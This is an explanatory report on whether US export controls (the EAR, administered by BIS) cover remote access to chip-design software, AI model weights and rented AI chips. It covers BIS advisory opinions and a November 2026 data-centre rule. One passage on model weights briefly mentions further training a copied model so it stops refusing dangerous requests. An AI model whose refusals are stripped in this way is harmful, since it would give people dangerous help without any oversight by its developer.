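# Whether US export controls should cover remote access to chip-design software and AI models

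## Export controls, chip-design software and AI models: the basics

Export controls are a government's rules on what people may send abroad, to whom and for what use. In the United States, the rules for civilian items that also have military uses are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. The regulations cover software and technical information as well as goods, but they developed around transfers in which someone ships an item, downloads it or shows it to a foreigner.

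Suppose an engineer at a Chinese chip company wants to use an American circuit-design program. The engineer can download the program and run it in Shanghai, or log in to it on a server in Singapore and do the same work. With the login, the program stays in Singapore and only the design is sent to China. The download is plainly an export because it puts a copy of the program in China. For more than a decade, BIS has interpreted the rules to mean that the login is not an export. The policy question is whether US export controls should cover it.

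AI models raise the same question. A Chinese company might obtain a model's weights, the learned numbers that make the model work, and run the model on its own machines. Or it might send questions to the model over the internet and receive answers, while the weights stay on their owner's servers. Such requests go through an application programming interface (API).

The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), traces the difficulty to the EAR's definition of "export", which dates from when goods were physically shipped and customers kept equipment on their premises. Congress has been considering bills, chiefly the Remote Access Security Act, that would give BIS authority over remote access.

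### What the regulations apply to

BIS draws its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). The government controls "items", which the U.S. Code's *Export Control Reform* chapter defines as commodities, software or technology. Technology means information needed to develop, produce or use an item. So a chip is a commodity, a program for designing chips is software, and the know-how for making chips is technology. Computing time and subscriptions do not clearly fit any of these categories.

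Under the act, "export" includes sending an item out of the United States in any manner. It also includes releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country, which lawyers call a deemed export. For example, a Chinese citizen on a work visa who reads controlled source code in a California office has received an export to China. Part 734 of the EAR, BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, leaves object code out of the deemed-export rule. Vendors usually deliver a program as object code, a compiled form that a machine can run but a person cannot readily read.

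The act requires the President to control exports, reexports (from one foreign country to another) and transfers to a new user or use within a foreign country. A separate power, in the U.S. Code's *Authority of the President* section, covers what US persons do, wherever they are. It applies even when no item subject to the EAR moves, but only to a short list of subjects, including nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, and foreign military, security and intelligence services.

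Every item in the United States, even a box of pencils in an Ohio warehouse, is "subject to the EAR". So is every US-origin item anywhere in the world, along with some foreign-made items that contain enough controlled US content or are made using US technology. The main exclusions are for items that other agencies control and for published information and software. An item can be subject to the EAR without needing a licence. BIS notes in its introduction to the rules that only a relatively small percentage of the exports within its jurisdiction require a licence application.

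### Lists, end uses and letters

Whether an export needs a licence depends on the item, its destination, who will use it and what for, and sometimes on what other help the exporter is giving. BIS's *General Prohibitions* set out ten bans based on these facts, two of which matter most here.

One ban is based on the Commerce Control List, which has ten categories, from nuclear materials to aerospace. Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), and BIS's *Commerce Control List Overview and the Country Chart* explains how to read one. In 3D991, which covers chip-design software, the 3 stands for electronics and the D for software. An E in place of the D, as in 3E991, stands for technology. The 99 marks a control that the United States maintains on its own, typically for anti-terrorism reasons. Exporters classify their own products, then look up the destination on a chart that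 has a column for each reason for control. An X in the relevant cell means that they need a licence unless an exception applies.

BIS gives the hypothetical example of exporting a $10,000 item to Chad. The chart has an X for Chad in the item's national security column but not in its anti-terrorism column. A single X means the exporter needs a license unless an exception applies. One exception covers only shipments worth up to $5,000, but another may apply.

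Items that are subject to the EAR but appear nowhere on the list get the label EAR99. They usually travel without a licence.

The other ban depends on the end use and the end user, and it can apply even to EAR99 items. An exporter may not knowingly send any item subject to the EAR to a user or a use that BIS has prohibited. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so deliberately not asking is no defence. Under BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, for example, anyone sending an item they know is meant for Chinese military intelligence needs a licence, whatever the item is, and BIS presumes that it will refuse. A newer control of this type has applied since 19 November 2026. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), it requires a licence to send advanced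 chips to a data centre anywhere in the world that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under US arms embargo. Even under this control, the licence applies to the chips and the use of the data centre that holds them.

BIS can also impose a licence requirement on one company at a time, through an "is-informed" letter. According to BIS (2024) guidance to industry, the agency uses the letter to tell the recipient that specified transactions now need a licence, which items or activities are covered, how it will judge applications and how to apply. A recipient who goes ahead without a licence faces the same administrative and criminal penalties as anyone else who breaks the EAR. Several of the end-use rules allow such letters. Under the rule on military end uses, BIS may notify a company individually, without publishing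 anything, where it sees an "unacceptable risk" of military use or diversion.

BIS used this tool on chip-design software in late May 2025, when it wrote to the three large vendors. One of them, Cadence, disclosed that it now needed a licence to export software and technology classified under 3D991 and 3E991 whenever a party to the transaction was in China, or was a Chinese military end user anywhere. Such letters had traditionally named particular entities, and the law firm Kirkland & Ellis, in *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* (2025), considered it new for BIS to treat a whole country as the diversion risk. Export Compliance Daily reported in *BIS Rescinds Is-Informed Letter Restrictions for Chip Design, Energy Companies* (2025) that BIS had withdrawn the letters by early July.

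The episode shows that BIS can impose a requirement in days and lift it just as fast, which is why officials like the instrument. But it binds only the companies that receive a letter, so a rival vendor without one could have gone on selling. More important for remote use, the end-use paragraphs let BIS require a licence for "specific exports, reexports, or transfers", but they do not let it decide that something else is an export. That limit came up in June 2026, when the Secretary of Commerce sent the AI company Anthropic a letter about foreign nationals' access to two of its models. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, found it unclear whether the letter covered use of the models over a network at all. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* brief infers that Anthropic read the letter as covering such use, because the company shut off access.

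### Chip-design software

An advanced chip holds billions of transistors, far more than anyone could draw or check by hand. Engineers instead take a design through a series of programs, known collectively as electronic design automation (EDA) software.

Engineers first use a hardware description language, which looks much like ordinary program code, to describe what the chip should do, such as add two numbers and store the result when the clock ticks. A simulator then runs this description against test inputs and shows where the behaviour is wrong. Design teams put a great deal of effort into this step because they can't patch a finished chip as they would an app. Next, a synthesis program translates the description into a network of logic gates, the small circuits that compute "and", "or" and "not". It picks the gates from a library that matches a particular factory's manufacturing process.

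Layout comes next. Place-and-route software positions every gate and draws the layers of metal wiring that connect them. Other tools estimate whether signals will arrive on time and how much power the chip will use. If signals would arrive late, engineers revise the design, often many times. In the final checks before manufacture, one program checks that the layout follows the factory's geometric rules, such as how close two wires may run, and another confirms that the layout matches the circuit the engineers intended. The factory uses the resulting file to make masks, the stencils through which it prints the chip.

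Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens EDA, the three vendors that received letters in 2025, dominate this business. The first two are American companies, and Siemens EDA is an American-based arm of the German group Siemens. *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, a study by Reinsch and Junusova for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes the United States as still the leading supplier but slowly losing share, and China as accounting for a significant part of the vendors' sales.

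Customers can get the tools in two forms. Traditionally, they install the software on their own computers. A licence key, usually a small file, unlocks particular tools for a certain number of users until a certain date. After installation, the vendor controls the software only through the key's expiry date and the supply of updates. Kirkland & Ellis noted that the 2025 letters did not affect copies already installed in China but did bar updates and patches. BIS clarified how its controls apply to licence keys in December 2024, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs in *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*.

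Hosted chip-design software runs on servers that the vendor or a cloud company operates, and customers use it over a network. Simulation and final checks need enormous computing power for short periods, so design firms have an ordinary commercial reason to prefer hosted software to buying machines that would sit idle for much of the year. The customer uploads a design, runs the tools and downloads the results without receiving a copy of the software. The vendor can see which accounts are using the software and can close an account the same day.

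If the vendor in the opening example sent the program from the United States to the Singapore server, it exported software to Singapore, and the ordinary rules on destination and end use applied to that transfer. The open question is how the rules treat a later login by someone in China.

### AI models, weights and API access

A large language model, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, consists of a comparatively short program and a very large collection of numbers called weights. The program's general design is often public. Developers set the weights by training, in which a computer predicts the next piece of a text, compares its prediction with the real text, adjusts the weights slightly and repeats the process an enormous number of times. When a user types in a question, the computer converts the words into numbers and uses the weights to calculate an answer piece by piece.

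The weights therefore hold the result of that expensive training, and they are ordinary files. Anyone with a copy and enough chips to run it can use the model without any contact with its developer. They can also train it further, for example to stop it from refusing dangerous requests, and pass on more copies. The developer cannot recall any of these copies.

API access gives the user only the model's answers. The developer can record prompts, refuse some of them, limit how many a customer sends, or cut the customer off. For many purposes the answers are enough, so the distinction between having a model and using it may matter less for security than it does in law. Someone who wants software written, or help breaking into a network, gets much the same help either way unless the developer intervenes.

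BIS has controlled weights by name only once, in its January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, which it never enforced. The rule created entry 4E091 for the weights of certain advanced models. Under the code described above, 4 stands for computers and E for technology, so BIS treated weights as a form of information rather than as software. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight, reports that the entry was removed when the November 2026 rule took effect.

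### Three categories of cloud service

Much of the argument over the bills depends on terms from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US standards agency. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011) sorts cloud services by how much the customer controls.

With infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the customer rents processing, storage and networks and can run any software on them, including an operating system of its choice. With platform as a service (PaaS), the provider manages the machines and operating systems, and the customer runs its own applications on them, using languages and tools the provider supports. With software as a service (SaaS), the customer uses the provider's application through a web browser or a program interface and controls little beyond a few settings.

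IAPS classifies renting AI chips as IaaS, training a model on a managed service as PaaS, and accessing a finished model as SaaS. NIST's definition of SaaS supports the last classification because it includes access through a "program interface", which covers a company calling a model through an API as well as a person typing into a chatbot. Hosted EDA is also SaaS under this definition, provided that the vendor runs the tools.

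| Use over a network | NIST category | What the customer controls | What stays with the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented AI chips | IaaS | Operating system and all software | The chips |
| Managed model training | PaaS | Its own model and data | The chips and the training environment |
| Hosted EDA, run by the vendor | SaaS | Its own designs and some settings | The design software and the machines |
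| Chatbot or model API | SaaS | Its prompts and some settings | The weights and the machines |

These categories do not fit every case perfectly. Mell and Grance wrote their definitions as a baseline for comparing services, not to prescribe how to deliver them, so a statute that borrows the categories uses them for more than their original purpose. Some AI companies let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it a little further on the customer's own data, without giving them the weights. The customer does more than adjust a setting but does not quite bring its own application. Similarly, a chip-design firm can rent bare machines from a cloud company and install EDA tools on them under its own licence key. The machines are IaaS, but the software is an installed copy like any other, and whoever installed it has sent it to the country where the machines are located.

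## Why using software over a network has not counted as an export

BIS has kept logins like the Shanghai engineer's outside its licensing rules because those rules apply when an item is moved or disclosed, not when someone merely benefits from it. This conclusion comes from several definitions in the regulations, read together, and from three letters that BIS wrote to companies between 2009 and 2014.

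### Export, deemed export and release

Section 734.13 of BIS's *Part 734* defines an export as "an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States". Emailing a program to Shanghai or carrying it there on a laptop is an export. The definition of a reexport is nearly identical, so the rules still cover a program that has already left for Singapore.

Under the same section, a deemed export is treated as an export to the foreign person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. An engineer who was born in Iran and later became a French citizen counts as French. A lawful permanent resident of the United States is not a foreign person.

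Under section 734.15, a release happens when a foreign person inspects an item and the inspection "reveals" technology or source code, or when people exchange such information in speech or writing. *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), which introduced most of the current definitions, explains that a brief look at a machine does not necessarily reveal how to build it, and that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release. Some commenters wanted the text to require that an inspection "actually" reveal something, but BIS thought its intent was already clear. Someone using a hosted program sees menus and results, which ordinarily reveal neither the source code nor the know-how needed to write the program.

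Separate rules cover passwords. A person who uses a password to take controlled technology from a database has caused its release and needs any licence that exporting it would require. The company that stored the technology is not responsible if a hacker steals it, unless the company conspired with the hacker or knew the theft would happen. Anyone who hands over a password knowing that it will lead to an unlicensed release needs the same authorisation as for transferring the technology itself.

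### Why source code and object code differ

The deemed-export rule is about knowledge that people can take home with them. BIS treats source code as technology for this purpose because someone who reads a simulator's source code can learn how it works. Running the object code shows an engineer what the simulator does but little about how its authors built it, so a Chinese engineer in California can run a controlled program without causing a deemed export.

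This exclusion does not extend to sending object code abroad, which is an export like any other.

A skilled person can reverse-engineer object code into something like the source code, yet BIS left object code out of the deemed-export rule. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a 2026 Harvard Law Review essay about access to an Anthropic model, argues from this that the mere possibility of laborious extraction does not seem to make something a release. The argument is even stronger for hosted software, because a remote user never holds the object code.

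### Published material and encrypted storage

Section 734.7 of the EAR excludes published software and technology, meaning anything made available to the public without restrictions on passing it on, for example in a library, at an open conference or on a public website. An open-source circuit simulator usually qualifies. The exclusion does not cover certain encryption software, or files ready for use in making firearms on computer-controlled machines. In 2016 one commenter called internet posting a loophole, because a site might be obscure and the posting brief, but BIS kept the provision.

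Commercial hosted software probably does not qualify, even when anyone can pay to subscribe, because the vendor lets the public use the program without giving them a copy they can reproduce and share.

Section 734.18 lists activities that are not exports, including launching an item into space and shipping goods to Puerto Rico. The important one for cloud computing is sending or storing encrypted technology or software, which must be unclassified. The encryption must meet a federal standard or work at least as well. It must also run "end to end", from the sender's own secure systems to the recipient's, with no third party holding the means to decrypt. Finally, nobody may intentionally store the data in a Country Group D:5 country. Data passing through China on the internet does not count as stored there.

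An American company can therefore keep encrypted blueprints on a server in Ireland without exporting them. The provision is less useful for computation, since a cloud provider's machines usually have to decrypt a file before working on it. It also does not help a vendor that sends controlled results to a foreign customer, because the customer needs the key to read them.

### The 2009 opinion: rented computing power

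An advisory opinion is BIS's written answer to someone who asks how the rules apply to particular facts. In October 2008 a company asked BIS about cloud computing and about grid computing, which spreads work over loosely connected machines. Customers would store data or run programs, and the provider would not see what they ran. The company mainly asked whether this service was subject to the EAR if the provider transferred no controlled software or technology.

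BIS (2009) concluded that using software over a network was not an export, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". BIS added that sending customers software to connect with is an export unless that software is public, and that manuals, instructions and consulting on how to use the service can count as technology.

The company also asked whether it had to check its customers' nationality. BIS said no, but warned that section 744.6, a separate rule on US persons, still applied. That rule requires US persons to have a licence for services they know will directly assist certain work on missiles or on chemical or biological weapons. A provider that knows a customer is doing missile work must therefore consider where the customer is.

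The letter also discusses a licence exception for exporting powerful computers, which barred nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from using the exported machines in person or over a network. BIS confirmed that this restriction still applied when a machine's owner used it to provide a service outside the EAR. The restriction ceased to apply only in clouds that drew on many machines at once, where nobody could tell which ones a user had reached. So BIS could already limit remote use in 2009, provided that it attached the limit to an export of hardware.

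BIS had more trouble deciding who exports the data that customers produce. Under the EAR, the exporter is the person in the United States who has the authority of a party that benefits from the transaction. BIS reasoned that the customer benefits but is abroad, so it cannot be the exporter. The provider is the exporter only if it acts as the customer's agent, and otherwise there is no exporter.

An American customer's position is clearer. In *The export control implications of cloud computing*, López-Casero (2011) expected the government to hold a US company responsible if it uploaded controlled data to a US cloud and someone in India downloaded it. BIS had not been asked about a provider that supplies the application as well as the machines, a question that came up five years later.

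### The 2011 opinion: foreign administrators

In its second letter, *Cloud Computing and Deemed Exports*, issued on 11 January 2011, BIS said that a cloud provider does not need deemed-export licences for foreign IT administrators who maintain its systems and might see customers' controlled technology. *Cloud Computing* (Braverman and Wong, 2013) explains that BIS relied on its earlier letter, reasoning that because the provider ships nothing, it is not an exporter and so makes no deemed export when an administrator monitors or screens customers' data.

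Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) objected that this misses the point of a deemed export. Someone who gives a foreign national access to controlled technology is a deemed exporter even if they export nothing in the ordinary sense. The objection is a good one, because the definition depends on whether a foreign person has received technology, not on whether the provider is an ordinary exporter.

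BIS's answer covered only administrators, not a provider's other foreign employees. It also did not decide who would be responsible if an administrator read controlled material. Braverman and Wong conclude by elimination that the customer would be, though customers often do not know where the servers are or who maintains them. The 2016 encryption provision later gave customers a way to avoid much of this risk, at least for data they only store.

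### The 2014 opinion: hosted applications

The third letter comes closest to hosted chip-design software. In September 2014 a company asked about "cloud-based storefronts", where customers use all of an application's functions without downloading it. It asked whether the 2009 position applied and whether it needed a licence to let certain foreign governments use restricted encryption software this way.

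BIS replied in its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) that no software is exported, because the foreign user sends data to a US server and gets the processed data back while the software stays on the server. BIS therefore saw no basis for requiring a licence, even for the government users. It added that if a vendor lawfully exports the software to create a storefront, government users who log in to that copy do not reexport it. By the same reasoning, the Shanghai engineer does not reexport the program from Singapore by logging in.

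But BIS also wrote that there "may be export of technology in this context". It gave no example and did not explain when a program's output becomes technology or who would be exporting it. This omission could matter a great deal for engineering software, whose whole purpose is to produce technical information, though it hardly matters for a spreadsheet.

According to Latham & Watkins, this letter let the software-as-a-service industry grow without treating every customer interaction as a potential export. The firm also cautions that all three letters depend on their particular facts and deal mainly with providers' duties. BIS warned the 2009 applicant that different facts might bring different obligations. Under Part 734, nobody may rely on an advisory opinion as a determination that an item is "subject to the EAR".

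All three letters predate the current definitions, but the 2016 rewrite did not undermine them. The earlier text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) already defined a reexport as "an actual shipment or transmission". In 2016 BIS also confirmed that the EAR do not control services as such, except under the rule on US persons and General Prohibition 10, which bars people from servicing an item in connection with a violation that has happened or is about to happen.

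### An ordered test for remote use

Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (November 2026) describes BIS's historical position that foreign use of software hosted in the United States was not an export as long as the users could not download the software and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. This position, the regulations and the letters together give the following test, and a vendor has to work through every step.

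1. **Is the item subject to the EAR?** Published software and technology usually are not. The vendor must still consider steps 5 and 6, because the rule on US persons can apply when no item subject to the EAR is involved.

2. **Has anyone sent the software to a server abroad?** That transfer was an export and may have needed a licence. Any conditions attached to it can restrict who may use the software later.

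3. **Does any software reach the user?** A download is an export of software. An article in the National Law Review warns that some hosted services also load code into the memory of the user's computer to make the service run faster, perhaps without the user noticing. This too is a transmission of software. Licence keys have the same classification as the software they unlock, and need the same authorisation. If BIS later imposes a licence requirement on a customer, the next renewal key needs a licence even if the original software did not.

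4. **Does the user receive source code or controlled technology?** It might come in a results file, a manual or a call with a support engineer. If the user is abroad, sending it is an export or reexport. If the user is a foreign person in the United States, revealing it is a deemed export.

5. **Does anyone know of a prohibited use?** If an item reaches the user, the end-use rules apply to it in the ordinary way. If none does, a US person may still need a licence to provide the service when it supports one of the weapons or military-intelligence activities that BIS restricts. Baker McKenzie note that BIS warned in 2025 that access to advanced chips for training AI models could also trigger its end-use controls.

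6. **Do sanctions apply?** The Treasury Department runs a separate system, and BIS reminded the 2009 applicant that some destinations and customers might require a Treasury licence.

At step 3, the better reading is that an ordinary account login is not a licence key. The regulation refers to keys that give users "the ability to use" software, and those words alone could describe a login. But BIS controls such a key alongside an export of the software it unlocks, and in 2014 it found no export when customers used an application on a server. A vendor that sends foreign customers actual key files is in a weaker position.

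### A spreadsheet and a simulator

Suppose a shop owner in Shanghai adds up sales with an EAR99 spreadsheet program that an American company hosts in Virginia. The program is subject to the EAR because it is in the United States, but it has not gone to a foreign server. The shop owner's browser receives some code, which is an export, but EAR99 software rarely needs a licence. The sales figures are not technology, the help pages are public, and the company has no reason to suspect a prohibited use. If sanctions do not apply either, the company needs no licence.

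If the company's support staff learn that the customer is calculating missile trajectories in the spreadsheet, continuing the service may require a licence. This is because the company now knows what it is helping with, even though the program is unchanged and still in Virginia.

The second example is a program that simulates how heat moves through metal parts. An American vendor hosts it in Texas, and a customer in Shanghai uploads the shape of a part and receives a report. The report includes tables from the vendor's own library of alloy data, which BIS controls as technology that needs a licence for China. The vendor therefore needs a licence to send the tables, even though letting the customer run the simulator remotely exports no software. If the customer were a Chinese citizen who opened the report during a short visit to Chicago, sharing the tables would be a deemed export to China.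 The vendor could avoid needing a licence by leaving the tables out.

The answer is less clear if the report contains only temperatures calculated from the customer's own design. Even a Chinese company's own technical data appears to become subject to the EAR once it reaches a server in Texas. Under a literal reading of the rules, returning the data to Shanghai is a transmission out of the country. The 2009 letter suggests that the vendor is not the exporter of what customers produce. But the provider in that case rented out computing capacity and could not see its customers' programs, whereas this vendor wrote the program that produced the result. In 2014, BIS raised the possibility of a technology export but went no further. A careful vendor would classify the kinds of output its program can produce and ask BIS about the doubtful ones.

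### Is this the right reading?

The text of the BIS regulations gives the strongest support for this reading. BIS controls the export of items, and software that stays on a server has not been sent anywhere. BIS also has separate, narrow rules for services. If every remote service already counted as an export, BIS would have had little reason to write a special rule for services that help with missiles. The State Department's rules on military equipment do control services directly related to defence articles, and the Treasury has restricted some cloud services to Russia. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, however, the Treasury acts under a different statute, which covers transactions and dealings in property as well as exports.

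A download and a login also carry different risks, because a vendor can close an account but cannot recall a program from a foreign hard drive. Treating each session as an export would require providers to know much more about their customers than the 2009 applicant did.

However, using software remotely can be as useful as having a copy. *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)*, published by Export Law Blog when BIS issued the 2014 letter, used the example of Photoshop, which a foreign user can operate on a US server exactly as if it were on a local drive. If a control is meant to stop someone from designing a weapon or an advanced chip, it hardly matters where the program runs. This is a serious objection to the policy, but a weaker one to BIS's reading, because the definition of an export refers to shipment and transmission, not usefulness.

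Critics can also point to deemed exports, which the law treats as exports although nothing has left the country, but this precedent is limited. Congress has written the concept into ECRA, and a deemed export still requires a foreign person to receive technology or source code, while a remote user may receive neither.

BIS's own conduct also suggests, though less firmly, that it lacked authority over remote access. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed new authority. But an agency might also support such a bill to avoid a lawsuit over authority it thinks it already has.

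BIS could change its present reading by proposing a broader definition of "export", because Part 734 describes how far BIS has used its legal authority, not the limits of that authority. The new definition would need support in a statute that Congress built around the export, reexport and transfer of items. BIS has not tried this for most software. It has gone part of the way for advanced chips: *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires licences for chips bound for certain data centres.

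## How the rules came to reach rented computing power

BIS began restricting remote use of advanced chips after Chinese companies started renting abroad the processors they could not lawfully buy. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, gives two examples. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre to train AI systems for finance and science. Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, agreed to a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese provider for access to 15,000 Blackwell B200 chips. When Tan wrote in May 2026, lawyers and officials generally treated such rentals as legal.

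### How much Chinese companies rent

Nobody has an actual count, so researchers estimate the total in "H100-equivalents", dividing a chip's peak speed by that of the H100, an Nvidia chip that BIS bars from China.

King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, sets an upper and a lower bound. For the upper bound, King starts with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that the main US chip designers sold from 2022 to 2025. Removing sales to China and to companies with no cloud business leaves about 16 million, and removing what the leading US AI labs use leaves about 11 million. Further deductions leave 9 million, which is the whole rental market, not just the part Chinese firms rent. The lower bound, 670,000, adds up the rentals that journalists and companies have reported. King thinks the true number is probably close to the lower bound, if the reports are accurate.

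ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates how much computing power China rents overseas. It assigns a range of possible sizes to each known or suspected cluster, the most uncertain being a ByteDance and Oracle project in Johor, Malaysia. It adds a multiplier for undiscovered rentals, then runs a simulation that repeatedly draws values from these ranges. The median is about 1.03 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. That would make renting China's largest source of computing power, ahead of domestic chips (904,000), legal imports (460,000) and smuggled chips (452,000).

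The two estimates agree fairly well, but both rely on public reports, and the multiplier is largely a guess. The importance of the rentals also depends on how much computing power China has without them. IAPS uses King's lower bound to say that renting could raise China's computing power by about 60 percent, which implies a base of about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk counts about 1.8 million, so the same rentals would add only 37 percent to its figure.

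Another of ChinaTalk's arguments, that network delays may prevent Chinese firms from using distant chips for large training runs, is unconvincing. The heavy communication in training takes place between chips inside the data centre, and Tan reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in Southeast Asia.

### Steps before the November rule

BIS tightened its chip controls in October 2023 with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*. Exporters could no longer send advanced chips to a third country if the chips were "for an entity" with its headquarters in China or Macau (National Law Review, *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, 2026). BIS did not state whether a chip in Malaysia was "for" a Chinese company that only rented time on it. Data centres multiplied in Malaysia and its neighbours while the question stayed open.

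In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule and issued guidance on AI training. BIS warned that exporters might need a licence to supply chips to a cloud provider if they knew that the provider would train models for a Chinese company and that the models would serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. US persons who supported such training might also need a licence. BIS also told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. But the guidance applied existing end-use rules, so it did not cover a Chinese company training an ordinary commercial chatbot.

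BIS dealt with remote users more directly in January 2026, when it relaxed its policy on the H200, an Nvidia chip from the generation before Blackwell. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a policy of refusing licences for China with case-by-case review. According to BIS's *News and Updates* (2026), applicants must show that the sale will not reduce the supply to US customers and that an independent US laboratory has tested the product. The law firm Pillsbury adds that total shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to US customers.

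Under another condition, described in Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), the buyer must screen its own customers so that unauthorised parties, particularly those on US restricted lists or with ties to foreign militaries, cannot use the chips remotely. BIS could demand this because the chips needed a licence. Oddly, this meant that a Chinese buyer of H200s had to screen remote users, while a Malaysian data centre could often obtain faster Blackwell chips without a licence.

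In June 2026 BIS issued guidance on Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), the licence requirement for advanced chips applies to such companies wherever they operate. But BIS did not require legitimate data centres to stop using the chips they already had.

### What the November 2026 rule requires

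BIS released the interim final rule on 16 November, and it took effect on publication three days later. An interim final rule binds companies immediately, but the agency may change it in response to comments. The comment period runs until mid-January 2027.

The central provision is section 744.24 of the EAR. It requires a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips, and the servers that contain them, when the sender knows they are going to a data centre that provides or will provide more than 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance" (TPP) to or for companies from Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. A company counts as being from one of these places if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters there. This includes a Chinese group's subsidiary in Tokyo, but a Japanese company does not count just because it has a Chinese employee.

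The rule applies to data centres anywhere outside the United States. That matters because Chinese firms have been looking well beyond Southeast Asia. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* reports that Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, has discussed renting 8,000 or more Blackwell chips in Europe. American companies' foreign data centres are not exempt, according to WilmerHale. A separate part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them, unless the recipient is a US-headquartered company and the exporter files monthly reports.

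BIS will judge licence applications under section 744.24 case by case and allows no licence exceptions. It does exclude computing power that a data centre provides only for a "commercial recommender system", which ranks or suggests products or content for a business such as an online shop or social network. The supplier must report the arrangement to BIS. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that a system that generates text, images, audio, video or software does not qualify, so a shop that adds a chatbot to its recommendation engine could lose the exclusion.

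### The threshold in chips

TPP measures how much arithmetic a chip can do at its peak. The basic operation in AI is a multiply-accumulate, which multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. The formula is:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulates per second) × (bit length of the numbers)

The 2 is there because each multiply-accumulate contains two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Chips work faster on shorter, less precise numbers, and multiplying by the bit length offsets this advantage.

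At its peak, an H100 performs about 989.5 trillion multiply-accumulates a second on 8-bit numbers. Its TPP is therefore 2 × 989.5 × 8, or 15,832. Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,832 gives 757.96, so 757 H100s stay below the threshold and 758 exceed it. The National Law Review article makes the same calculation for other hardware:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---:|---:|
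| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |

This limit is low for a company that trains large models. If each chip is counted at the B200's figure, INF Tech's 2,300 chips would come to about 83 million TPP, nearly seven times the limit, and Tencent's 15,000 chips would come to 540 million, or 45 times the limit. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence.

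BIS counts the access that the covered companies receive, not the data centre's total capacity. Suppose a data centre in Osaka has 5,000 H100s and rents 700 of them to a Chinese company. That is about 11.1 million TPP, so section 744.24 does not require a licence. If the company rents another 100 at the operator's Tokyo site, and the two sites share work over a network, BIS treats the sites as "linked data centres" and adds the access together. The total is now about 12.7 million TPP, and anyone who knowingly sends additional advanced chips to Osaka needs a licence. On the wording of section 744.24, this applies even if the new chips will serve only Japanese customers.

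### What suppliers and data centres must find out

The licence requirement depends on what the supplier knows, and BIS has now specified what it expects a supplier to learn. The supplier should find out how the data centre checks its customers, and whether anyone in China or another covered country directly or indirectly owns or controls those customers. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

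The duties continue after delivery. If the Osaka operator bought its chips for Japanese customers and later rents 800 to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change of use as a "transfer (in-country)", which needs a licence. The operator is responsible even if it did not take part in the original import. Suppliers who ship without a licence must warn recipients about this, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). A company cannot avoid the rules by building the chips into a foreign product, because BIS does not apply the usual allowance for small amounts of US content here.

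Data centres that already provided a "significant" volume of computing power to covered companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence to continue. BIS did not define "significant" here, though A&O Shearman think it reasonable to expect the 12 million threshold to apply. An operator that continues without a licence risks future restrictions on its chip supplies.

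BIS also says that some of these operators have been breaking the law since 2023. It reads the older rule, section 744.23, to mean that a chip is "for" a Chinese company if that company is the data centre's exclusive or primary remote user, taking more than half of its computing power. BIS wants companies that broke this rule to report themselves. The words "for an entity" can mean this, but BIS did not say so while the industry was building data centres for Chinese tenants. Legal 500 describes the earlier controls as not barring remote access at all. Operators can therefore reasonably complain about lack of notice, even if BIS's reading is right.

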